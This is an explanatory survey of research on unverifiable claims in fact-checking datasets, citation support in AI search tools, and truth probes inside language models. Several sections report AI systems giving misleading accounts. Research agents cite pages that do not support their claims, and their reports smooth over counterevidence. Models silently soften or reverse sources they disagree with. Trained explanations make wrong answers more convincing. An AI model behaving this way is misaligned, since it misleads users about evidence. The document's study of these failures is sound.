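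A dataset that records only the verdict gives the same label, NEI (not enough information), to a claim about Caesar's sneeze, which no evidence available today can settle, and to "Riga is in Latvia" when the only evidence is a paragraph about Riga's architecture that never mentions the country. To tell whether a claim is unverifiable, one has to know where the evidence came from and what else the checker could have consulted, and datasets differ a great deal on both.

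James Thorne and colleagues released FEVER in 2018, with 185,445 claims that crowd workers wrote by taking facts from Wikipedia and often altering them. Other workers then looked in Wikipedia for sentences that supported or refuted each claim. They were to choose "not enough info" (NEI) if no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle it. The data file also tags every NEI claim "NOT VERIFIABLE". One of these claims is that Colin Kaepernick became a starting quarterback during the 49ers' 63rd season in the National Football League. But this claim is true, and it can be checked by counting seasons. The 49ers joined the league in 1950, and Kaepernick became their starter in 2012, which was their 63rd season in it.

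FEVER supplies no evidence for its "not enough info" (NEI) claims, because the annotators found none. A verifier, the part of a system that gives the verdict, needs both a claim and evidence as input, so anyone who trains one on FEVER has to choose text to pair with the NEI claims. Thorne and colleagues tried using either a random sentence from Wikipedia or a sentence from a page that resembled the claim.

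SciFact, a dataset from 2020, contains 1,409 claims about biomedical findings. Experts wrote the claims from sentences that cite other papers, and the abstracts of the cited papers serve as evidence. If an abstract neither supports nor refutes a claim, the pair gets the third label. A single sentence can also be insufficient even when the full abstract settles the claim. For example, one claim is that removing a chemical mark called H3K9me3 makes it easier to reprogram human cells for cloning. A sentence in a relevant abstract says only that faulty reprogramming can cause defects in cloned embryos. That sentence is on the right subject but doesn't mention the mark, and other text in the same abstract settles the claim.

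For AVeriTeC (2023), annotators break each professionally fact-checked claim into questions, answer them from web pages, and choose a verdict. Suppose a politician says that a rival once promised in a private meeting to close a hospital. An annotator might ask whether there is any record of the meeting, find none, and choose "not enough evidence". A fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers both claims whose truth may be open because sources conflict and claims that can be literally true but are faulty because of what the speaker left out.

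For *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers turned yes-or-no questions from search engine users into claims. FEVER uses only the introductions of Wikipedia articles, but AmbiFC divides whole articles into passages. Annotators judge each passage separately, so one claim can get several verdicts. A passage is neutral if none of its sentences bears on the claim. Annotators could also mark a neutral passage as relevant, or mark a supporting or refuting verdict as uncertain.

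One of the claims is "It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation", and the passage says that recording one secretly is illegal. Some annotators chose "refuted" because open recording is legal, while others chose "neutral" because the claim doesn't specify whether the recording is secret. More evidence about Illinois law would not resolve the disagreement.

### When annotators disagree about the verdict

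Agreement on verdicts is far from perfect in any of the four datasets. The published figures are a kappa of 0.68 for FEVER, 0.75 for SciFact and 0.62 for AVeriTeC, and 0.49 for AmbiFC on a similar scale called Krippendorff's alpha. (Comparing them closely would be a mistake, since the statistics, the annotators and the tasks all differ.)

AmbiFC best shows where the disagreement comes from. Two annotators read each passage, and if either chose "supported" or "refuted", at least three more read it. Among passages with five or more annotators, agreement (alpha) was 0.553 where nobody had expressed any doubt and 0.206 where somebody had, so annotators often seem to know when a case has another reasonable reading. Annotators who gave different verdicts also tended to rely on different sentences, a pattern that careless clicking would be unlikely to produce. On passages where verdicts differed,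 agreement about which sentences were evidence was 0.264 among all annotators, but 0.565 among those who had reached the same verdict.

Glockner and colleagues therefore keep every reader's label. If three of five readers choose "refuted" and two choose "neutral", a model should predict 60% "refuted" and 40% "neutral". This preserves information that a majority verdict would discard. But those percentages describe how people read the claim and the passage, not how probable the claim is.

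### What does a verifier learn from missing evidence?

Since researchers often have to construct the evidence for NEI claims, a model may learn to recognise the construction. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested this with a procedure they call NEI-CAP. They built five versions of SciFact with comparable supported and refuted claims and changed only what the NEI claims came with:

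- a placeholder, which is a fixed marker meaning that there is no evidence;
- unrelated passages, taken from other claims or documents;
- position-biased sentences, which decide nothing and come from predictable places in a document;
- near-miss passages, which a keyword search found because they share many words with the claim, but which don't settle it;
- cited passages that come from a document linked to the claim but lack the deciding sentence.

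A verifier can easily spot the first three without understanding the claim, by looking for the marker, a change of subject or a typical kind of sentence. The last two are hard to spot because the text is on topic, so the verifier has to notice what is missing.

Hard cases are also difficult to construct correctly. Two people reviewed 250 near-miss and cited examples and found that in 27 of them, about one in nine, the evidence did support or refute the claim. They agreed well on whether the evidence was insufficient (kappa 0.74), but much less on the kind of insufficiency (0.36). After removing the bad examples, the easy ones and any whose claims might overlap with the training data, the researchers had 54 hard cases for the final test.

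They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on each version separately. The first column of figures gives its F1 for the NEI label on new examples like those it was trained on. The other columns give its results on the 54 hard cases, averaged over three training runs.

| Evidence for NEI claims in training | F1 on the same kind | Hard cases recognised as NEI | Called supported | Called refuted |
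| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |
| Unrelated | 0.995 | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Near-miss | 0.675 | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Cited | 0.578 | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The verifier trained on placeholders got every test case of that kind right but recognised none of the 54 hard cases. With a sample this small, its true rate on hard cases could be as high as 6.6%, which would be little better. On average it gave NEI a probability of 1.3% on these cases, and it usually labelled the claim supported. Anyone who compared only the first column would choose the placeholder version over the near-miss version, even though the verifier learned far more from the near-miss version.

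Qiu and colleagues include the placeholder as a deliberately bad example, so its poor result is unsurprising. The verifier trained on unrelated passages learned mainly to detect when the passage and the claim were about different subjects. This result is more worrying, because random text is a natural way to supply the missing evidence for unverifiable claims in a dataset like FEVER.

The placeholder verifier recognised 89.8% of another 114 human-checked cases, in which the insufficient evidence came from the same document as the deciding evidence. This result seems to contradict the others, probably because the evidence was short. It averaged about 24 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 217 in the near-miss and cited cases and two in the placeholders. A verifier that had learned to label any claim with short evidence as NEI would do well on these cases by accident. Results from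 a related model, SciBERT, support this explanation. After training on position-biased sentences, it recognised all 114 insufficient cases, but when the same claims came with evidence that settled them, it gave the right verdict less than 1% of the time.

Training on a mix of evidence kinds helps if the mix includes hard ones. DeBERTa recognised 17.8% of the 54 hard cases after training on the three easy kinds, 77.0% after training on the two hard kinds, and 91.5% after training on all five. Even with all five, its F1 was about 0.80 on near-miss and cited evidence and 0.90 on the easy kinds, so a single average would still overstate how well it recognises insufficient evidence.

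Training on placeholders can make larger models lose an ability they already have. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model from 2024, recognised 96.3% of the hard cases with no special training, though partly by choosing NEI too often. After training on placeholders, it recognised 1.1%. When it was trained on the two hard kinds instead, it recognised 90.0% and became much better at identifying refuted claims.

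The failure also appeared outside SciFact. HoVer is a dataset of claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the researchers removed one necessary fact from the evidence for some of these claims. A verifier trained on placeholders never marked the evidence as insufficient in these cases. Even with part of the evidence missing, it gave a 98.1% probability of "supported" to a claim about which competitions the rugby player Brett Herron's team plays in. No one had manually checked the HoVer examples, so the remaining evidence may have been sufficient for a few claims, but that could not explain a score of zero on a test set this large.

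### How do systems do on real claims?

Real claims are harder, and systems do worst on the third label. In the second AVeriTeC shared task, held in 2025, teams used open models and limited computing power. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system scored above 0.1 on "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) later compared the competition's winner, AIC CTU, and runner-up, SANCTUARY, with much simpler methods on four datasets. The table gives the F1 for each verdict on AVeriTeC. The scores for the last two verdicts are somewhat higher than in the competition, probably because it also required adequate evidence for each verdict.

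| System | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Word statistics of the claim, no evidence | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with retrieved evidence | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| SANCTUARY | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| AIC CTU | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

A method that is given no evidence scores highest on "not enough evidence." It can only have learned which sorts of claims tend to get that verdict. The class is small, so the differences between scores of 0.19 and 0.26 may be noise, but none of the systems does much better than guessing.

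Models chose "refuted" too often on AVeriTeC. It is the most common verdict in that dataset so, as with ClaimCheck, it is the safest guess when a system is uncertain. Usmanova and colleagues add that incomplete evidence often looks like a contradiction. In one of their examples, the claim was that a vaccine reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The system retrieved a figure of 70% from a different part of the trial and labelled the claim "refuted", although it was true.

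Systems can also be biased towards NEI, treating a difference in wording as a lack of evidence. When systems checked informal posts about the climate against scientific abstracts, their more common error was to choose NEI for a claim that the evidence supported. One system did this with "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis", which shares almost no vocabulary with a research paper. In SciFact, a system chose NEI for a claim that a drug "inhibits" tumour growth because the abstract used "suppresses".

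A stronger model doesn't remove the difficulty. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 81.0% of the time with no evidence, 87.3% with the annotators' evidence, and only 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword search. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck. Retrieval does limit the score, but the score is questionable here because the answer key is based on the annotators' evidence, even when Claude saw only the retrieved passages. If those passages were useless and Claude answered "not enough evidence", it followed its instructions and judged them correctly, but the test counted its answer as an error.

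A system may fail to use evidence that it has. Pavlíček and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5, a model with nine billion parameters, a small collection of passages in which almost any search would find the relevant evidence. Their system wrongly answered NEI for 34 claims from FEVER, a harder version of FEVER, and AVeriTeC. In 33 of those cases, the model had been shown all of the annotated evidence. The model itself abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, which the system's safety rules changed to NEI because, for example, the model had not marked any passage as supporting that verdict. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict, and the rules replaced that with NEI. Someone who saw only the final answer would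 think that the search had failed.

Professional fact-checks also contain few claims that nobody could settle, which makes it hard to test whether models abstain when they should. The American site PolitiFact rates claims on a scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", with no rating for an unsettled claim. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, added a "not enough information" option and tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. They counted abstaining as correct when their search had failed to find PolitiFact's article on the claim, which happened for about 3% of claims. The models' abstentions matched those cases poorly. However, this standard is too strict for some claims. One claim is that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on land owned by Bill Gates, and a model can reasonably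 call that false without reading PolitiFact.

When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced their small collections of passages with the complete sources, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Among the Wikipedia claims, the loss was in those labeled NEI. For 39 of these 65 claims, the small collection had contained nothing on the subject, so its passages were unrelated to the claim, like those in NEI-CAP. The full Wikipedia supplied related text, which the model may have mistaken for proof. The model may also have found real evidence that FEVER's annotators had missed, as they did with Kaepernick, in which case some of these "errors" are correct verdicts. Someone would have to reread the claims with the new passages to find out how many.

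## What does a citation show about a claim?

A citation shows, at best, that a source supports a claim. The source may be wrong, and many true claims have no source attached. AI search tools now put links beside their answers, so their users need to know how much a link proves. Researchers use the term "attribution" for linking statements to supporting sources.

### "According to this source"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the central definition in this research, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). Suppose a system makes a statement s at time t and cites passages P. The statement is attributable to P if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

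The reader first has to fill in whatever the conversation left out. If a chatbot answers "he was 25 years old", the full claim to check may be that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. It also matters when the statement is made, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now.

A passage can support a statement without containing it. If it gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, the hearer can work out his age at the release. How much reasoning to allow is a matter of judgement. A passage may give the running times of three films, which add up to 558 minutes, but only a hearer who knows that the films make up the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy would agree that the passage supports a statement of the trilogy's length.

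Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality and the truth of the statement to other measures. The table shows how a claim can be supported, true or checkable without being all three.

| Statement and citation | Does the source support it? | Is it true? | Can anyone check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Riga is in Estonia", citing a blog that says so | Yes | No | Yes, with a map |
| "Riga is in Latvia", with no citation | There is no source | Yes | Yes, with a map |
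| "Riga is in Latvia", citing an article about its architecture that never mentions the country | No | Yes | Yes, with a map |
| "Caesar sneezed in 60 BC", citing a blog that says so | Yes | Almost certainly | Nobody, with any known record |

In practice, AI search tools also sometimes cite bad sources faithfully. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that these tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, although the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. An answer that accurately repeats such a post passes the AIS test.

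### Splitting an answer into claims

Long answers usually mix supported and unsupported statements, so auditors split them up. For *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), annotators broke biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 of these. The annotators removed irrelevant facts and marked the others "supported" or "not supported" by Wikipedia. The score is the share of supported facts. It was 58% for the ChatGPT of the time and 71% for Perplexity, which could search the web.

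The label "not supported" covered very different cases. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts and found that 13 were contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were wrong when checked against a whole page, often because Wikipedia didn't mention something it should have if it were true. Five were subjective statements. One resulted from a mistake in Wikipedia, which described a film as bringing its director "various" awards in the text but listed one in a table.

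*HalluLens* (2025) describes SAFE, a 2024 method that checks claims with Google searches instead of Wikipedia. SAFE classifies each claim as supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the question, and discards the irrelevant ones. But it still labels a relevant claim "not supported" if nobody could check it.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that both methods extract every statement, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split one description of a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", so the trivial parts of a doubtful superlative could raise the score. VeriScore extracts only claims about a specific event or state and leaves out advice, fiction and opinion. Human raters preferred its lists of claims over SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

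VeriScore defines three verdicts: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. When annotators compared 320 claims with search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because so few were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into "unsupported" for the published score. The search results had not settled about 94% of the "unsupported" claims in that sample. As with the LLMpedia articles, anyone who reads "unsupported" as "false" would greatly overestimate the number of known errors.

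Suppose a model writes this paragraph: "Vannevar Bush was born in Massachusetts in 1890. He published 'As We May Think' in 1945 and died in 1964. He ate eggs on his tenth birthday. His life is an inspiration." The first three of its six claims (his birthplace, birth year and essay) are correct. Sources contradict the fourth, dating his death to 1974. Suppose no record mentions the eggs. The last claim is a value judgement.

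| Scheme | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Two labels, all six claims | 50% supported, 50% not supported |
| Two labels, without the value judgement | 60% supported, 40% not supported |
| Three labels, without the value judgement | 60% supported, 20% contradicted, 20% inconclusive |

If we replace the wrong date with a second detail about breakfast that no record mentions, the two-label scores stay the same, although the paragraph no longer contains a known falsehood. With three labels, the contradicted share falls from 20% to zero. Like Caesar's sneeze, both breakfast claims pass a filter that checks only a claim's wording.

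VeriScore also rewards longer answers. The score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of claims with support and R is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, up to a maximum of 1. The paragraph about Bush includes an invented date and breakfast, but with K = 5 it has P = R = 0.6 and scores 0.6. An answer that gave only his correct birth year would have P = 1 and R = 0.2, and would score lower, at 0.33.

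A method can also convert labels about evidence into probabilities. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), which uses VeriScore to prepare training data, gives supported claims a confidence above 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. The claim about Caesar's sneeze would count as inconclusive and get about 0.5.

### How good are the citations in AI search?

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check four early AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, on 1,450 queries. They defined citation recall as the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision as the share of citations that support their statements. A system that cited many irrelevant sources alongside the relevant ones could have high recall but low precision. The average recall was 51.5%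 and the average precision was 74.5%.

Models' citations now usually link to working pages on the right subject, but those pages often don't support the claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. For each of the 11 leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant. But the share of cited claims that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

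Onweller and colleagues call this measure "factual accuracy", but a true claim scores zero if the cited page doesn't mention it. Their software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which is unfair if the model meant it only for the last one. Neither problem explains why support fell as the agents searched more. When the limit on search tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the supported share dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

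Audits of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, seem to give conflicting results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split the answers into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them, and that the quality of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the answers reported them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 overviews on medical questions and found that 20.8% of the statements were factual but had no citation. Of the statements that could be compared with their own citations, only 47.1% were supported.

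The startup Oumi did a third analysis, of Google's AI Overviews. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. If nine in ten answers were correct and 44% of those were fully supported, about 40% of all answers were both correct and fully supported.

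| Audit of AI Overviews | What it judged | Share with support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Single claims | 89.0% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Medical statements with their own citations | 47.1% |
| Oumi, after the move to Gemini 3 | Whole answers, if correct | 44% |

The size of the unit can explain much of the gap between the first and last rows. If an answer contains seven claims and each independently has an 89% chance of being supported, the chance that all seven are supported is 0.89 to the power of 7, or 44%. The medical figure needs another explanation. Its subject was harder, and both low figures come from versions of the same automatic judge, Oumi's HallOumi, which may be stricter than the one Xu and colleagues used.

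Support is still useful evidence of truth. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that claims with no support in any page that an agent cited or retrieved were less factual than the others. Many claims were supported by search results that the agent had read but not cited. A missing citation therefore doesn't show that the model made the claim up.

### When every citation checks out but the conclusion does not

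A research report can also overstate what its sources show when taken together. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). In one of their examples, a report concluded that one way of generating images looked more promising than the approach behind Stable Diffusion. It cited the paper on Emu3, a model that beat a Stable Diffusion model in human ratings. But a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than that model on an automatic test.

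To measure smoothing, the researchers had one program search the cited documents for support and another search for qualifications and counterevidence. A language model then rated each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Across four sets of questions, 85–93% of the conclusions from Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading. The figure was 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 25–27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A program that searches for qualifications will nearly always find some, so the differences between systems are more informative than the percentages themselves.

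### Entailed, contradicted or unverifiable

In the 2025 SciHal competition, nine teams built systems to decide whether scientific references entailed a claim, contradicted it or left it unverifiable. The organisers took 500 questions from users of an academic research assistant, had a system answer them from scientific abstracts, and used a language model to insert errors into 75% of the claims. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which combined the votes of three small fine-tuned models and reached an F1 of 0.60, weighted by label frequency. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with no training for the task, scored 0.49.

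The test contained only claims on which a human expert and a language model had disagreed, so scores on ordinary claims would probably be higher. Further experts settled the disagreements, but the answer key was still inconsistent. When a claim included information that the reference lacked, the official label was sometimes "unverifiable" and sometimes "contradiction", with nearly identical justifications. Schopf and colleagues suggest that the trained models did better partly because they had learned the annotators' habits. A higher score in this competition may therefore not mean that a model is better at distinguishing missing evidence from counterevidence.

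Splitting claims into parts, the standard first step of an audit, lowered DeepSeek-R1's score to 0.44. The model would reject a whole claim over one detail that the reference didn't mention, while the experts often accepted claims whose overall meaning matched the reference.

### Do explanations help readers spot wrong answers?

Many answers come with an explanation instead of a source. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether these explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They divided answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater who saw no explanation had judged it correctly. Their score is the accuracy of raters who did see the explanation, averaged across the four groups. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but scores only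 0.5.

In a test with 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152. The explanations didn't noticeably help, but the test is too small to show that they did harm.

In larger tests that used language models as raters, more accurate models tended to give explanations that were less useful for detecting errors. Preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, may be part of the cause. For one small model, Tulu 3.1, this training reduced the raters' accuracy on the hardest wrong answers to school arithmetic problems from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it makes wrong explanations more fluent and so removes clues to the errors.

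Rewriting the explanations in a simpler or less confident style didn't reliably help, because it gave the reader no new information about the claims. Comparing several attempts at a mathematics problem and pointing out where they disagreed raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, having a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mark individual claims as incorrect or not verifiable raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

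### When "confirmed" becomes "claims"

Models sometimes report a source as less certain than it is. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model versions on summarising 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their main claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and conflicted with it in the other. Both documents presented their claim as the conclusion of a large study. All the models were less faithful to the documents they disagreed with, by 4 to 32 percentage points.

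One failure the researchers counted was softening, where the document says a study "confirmed" something and the summary says it "claims" it. Reversal, where the summary silently states the opposite of the document, was often a bigger problem. On documents about sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, preference optimisation raised the share of Tulu 3 70B's summaries with reversals from 6.2% to 46.9%, while softening rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. But when seven models summarised 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, softening was the main failure and reversals almost disappeared.

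A model that writes "a trial confirmed that vitamin C cures colds" seems to endorse a falsehood, because "confirmed" implies that the claim is true. Softening the verb is one way to avoid this. The model can also keep the verb by writing "the document says that a trial confirmed that vitamin C cures colds" and adding that other evidence disagrees. This shows the reader how strongly the claim was worded in the document and what the model thinks of it. Zahraei and colleagues count a separate, open disclaimer of this kind as faithful.

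Silent softening is a fault in a summary because it hides the model's opinion in the choice of a verb. Using "says" for every source would express no opinion, but if a model uses "claims" only for sources it doubts, readers can't tell whether the doubt comes from the document or the model. The model's doubt may also be wrong. A model whose training ended in 2024 might write that a newspaper "claims" that US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, and so cast doubt on an accurate report.

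The AIS test is poorly suited to catching summaries that are weaker than their source. If a document says that researchers confirmed something, then according to the document they also claimed it, so the weaker statement passes. Smoothing, by contrast, fails the test because it goes beyond the source. An audit that looks only for unsupported statements will therefore miss many of the weaker summaries.

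Telling models to leave out their own opinions can make them less faithful to a source. Gemma 3 12B became 26 points less faithful on socially sensitive subjects when given such an instruction, largely because the instruction banned the disclaimers it had been adding to its accurate restatements of the claims. A better instruction would ask the model to keep the source's wording and put any disagreement in a separate sentence. This applies when someone wants to know what a document says, but a user who asks whether to take vitamin C for a cold needs the model's own assessment.

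## Do language models represent a third state besides true and false?

Researchers can often tell, from the numbers inside a small language model, whether a statement is true, false or about something invented. This suggests that models have a third state for claims they can't classify as true or false. But almost all the statements in the third group contain made-up names, so researchers may only be detecting that the names are new to the model.

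### How does a truth probe work?

A language model splits a sentence into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of up to several thousand numbers, called its activations, which the later layers use. A truth probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and predicts the statement's truth value, without changing the language model.

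To train a probe, researchers run statements with known truth values through the model and save the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. The simplest method is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, θ. A new statement with activations h gets the score

h · θ + β,

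where β is a constant that puts zero halfway between the two averages. A positive score means "true" and a negative one means "false".

Suppose each statement were represented by only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for true statements and (0, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (4, 0) and β is −8. A new statement at (3, 1) scores 4, so the probe labels it true. A statement about the invented city of Staakess might be at (0.5, 9). It scores −6, so the probe confidently labels it false, although the 9 is unlike anything in the training data. The second number has no effect on the score because it didn't help separate true statements from false ones in training.

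Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced the supervised version of this idea in 2023. They trained a small neural network on the last token's activations, and according to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), they tried several layers and kept the best. Collin Burns and colleagues used contrasting pairs of statements to reduce the need for truth labels, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues added a second direction for whether the sentence contains a negation. Most of this work assumed that true and false are opposite ends of one line, so that weak support for a claim is strong support for its denial. Even with a second direction, Bürger and colleagues' probe classified statements only as true or false.

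### Three labels and some invented cities

In *The Trilemma of Truth*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad looked for a third state in 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, all released in 2024. They call a statement "neither" for a model if the information stored from its training does not support either the statement or its denial strongly enough to reach a threshold.

Support for a claim and support for its denial add up to 1 in ordinary probability, so a "neither" statement would sit near the middle of the line between true and false. A separate third direction makes more sense if support for both can be low at once, as with belief functions, which can leave most of the mass unassigned to either.

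They built three datasets to test this.

| Dataset | Source of the real names | Statements | Example of "neither" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City Locations | GeoNames, a geographical database | 7,252 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate |
| Medical Indications | DrugBank, a database of medicines | 6,903 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia |
| Word Definitions | WordsAPI, a dictionary | 8,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging |

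Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text these models were trained on, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented city names that should not appear in any model's training data. They used a program to generate 500 names based on which letters tend to follow which in real city names. Removing names that appeared in GeoNames left 310. They then removed any name for which a Google search returned a city with a nearly identical name, which left 219. They paired each invented city with an invented country.

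About half of the statements contain "not", and a statement about Staakess and its denial are both labeled "neither". This labeling assumes that such statements are neither true nor false, which philosophers dispute. If "Staakess is located in Marbate" is false, then its denial is true, and both are mislabeled.

### From tokens to three verdicts

Most truth probes read only the last token, which may be a full stop. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the sentence first becomes true or false at "Latvia", and a model may not carry that information forward to the end. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore designed a probe, sAwMIL, that learns which tokens to read. (The name stands for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning.) They train the part that recognises true statements like this:

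1. They treat each statement as a bag of tokens and fit a boundary between the true statements and the rest. Every token from a false or "neither" statement should fall on the negative side. A true statement needs only one token on the positive side, so the requirement applies to the average of its tokens. If one token out of ten is at +1 and the others are at −1, the average is −0.8, so −0.8 is enough.
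2. They score all the tokens in the true statements with this boundary. A token gets the label "positive" if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". All the other tokens get the label "negative".
3. They fit a new boundary to the individual tokens, using these labels.

They repeat the procedure for false statements and for "neither", then convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

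The last stage, conformal prediction, decides when the probe should abstain. Suppose a statement gets 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither. Each label receives a misfit score,

(1 − (its probability − the highest other probability)) / 2,

which is 0.25 for true, 0.75 for false and 0.80 for neither. The researchers have already computed this score for the correct labels of some statements that they kept out of training. They drop a label if at most about 10% of those scores were as bad. If exactly one label survives, it is the verdict, and otherwise the probe abstains. The surviving labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, but this guarantee covers only new statements of the same kind as the ones kept back. It says nothing about Caesar's sneeze.

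### What did the probes find?

The table shows sAwMIL's Matthews correlation coefficient for sorting statements into the three groups, averaged over the 16 models. A score of 1 means perfect sorting and 0 means random guessing. These figures include the statements on which the full method would abstain.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
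| Cities | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Medicines | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| Words | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 |

The probe works well within each subject and transfers fairly well to the others. So whatever it detects isn't specific to cities or medicines.

The older probes did much worse, even after Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added conformal prediction so that a statement unlike both the true and the false ones could count as "neither". The probes still confidently labelled many statements about invented things "true" or "false", and which label they gave depended on the model. The probe of Bürger and colleagues labelled practically all of the "neither" city statements false in Gemma-2-9B, and 98% of them true in the chat version of the same model. One would expect this if the statements are off to one side, like the one at (0.5, 9), and happen to fall toward the true or the false end of the probe's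 direction.

Asking the models directly also worked badly. They tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. It still had the best score on cities, 0.82, but scored only 0.35 on words.

The comparison with the older probes is uneven, though, because only sAwMIL was trained on "neither" statements. An ordinary three-way classifier, also trained on such statements but only on their last tokens, did about as well as sAwMIL when applied only to last tokens, but worse when applied to whole sentences. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from including "neither" examples in training, and the more elaborate method mainly helps when the claim's location in the text is unknown.

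### Are true and false opposites?

If true and false were opposite ends of one line, the probe's directions for "true" and "false" would be exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with the effective rank, which is close to 1 for two directions on a single line and at most 2 for any two directions. It was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the ordinary three-way classifier. By the usual formula, two directions of equal length 120 degrees apart have an effective rank of about 1.93.

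They conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. But the way they trained the probes could produce this result even in a symmetrical model. Suppose the true statements are at (1, 0), the false ones at (−1, 0) and the "neither" ones at (0, 1), so that true and false are exact opposites. The direction that separates the true statements from the other two groups by the widest margin is (1, −1), and for the false statements it is (−1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the effective rank is 2.

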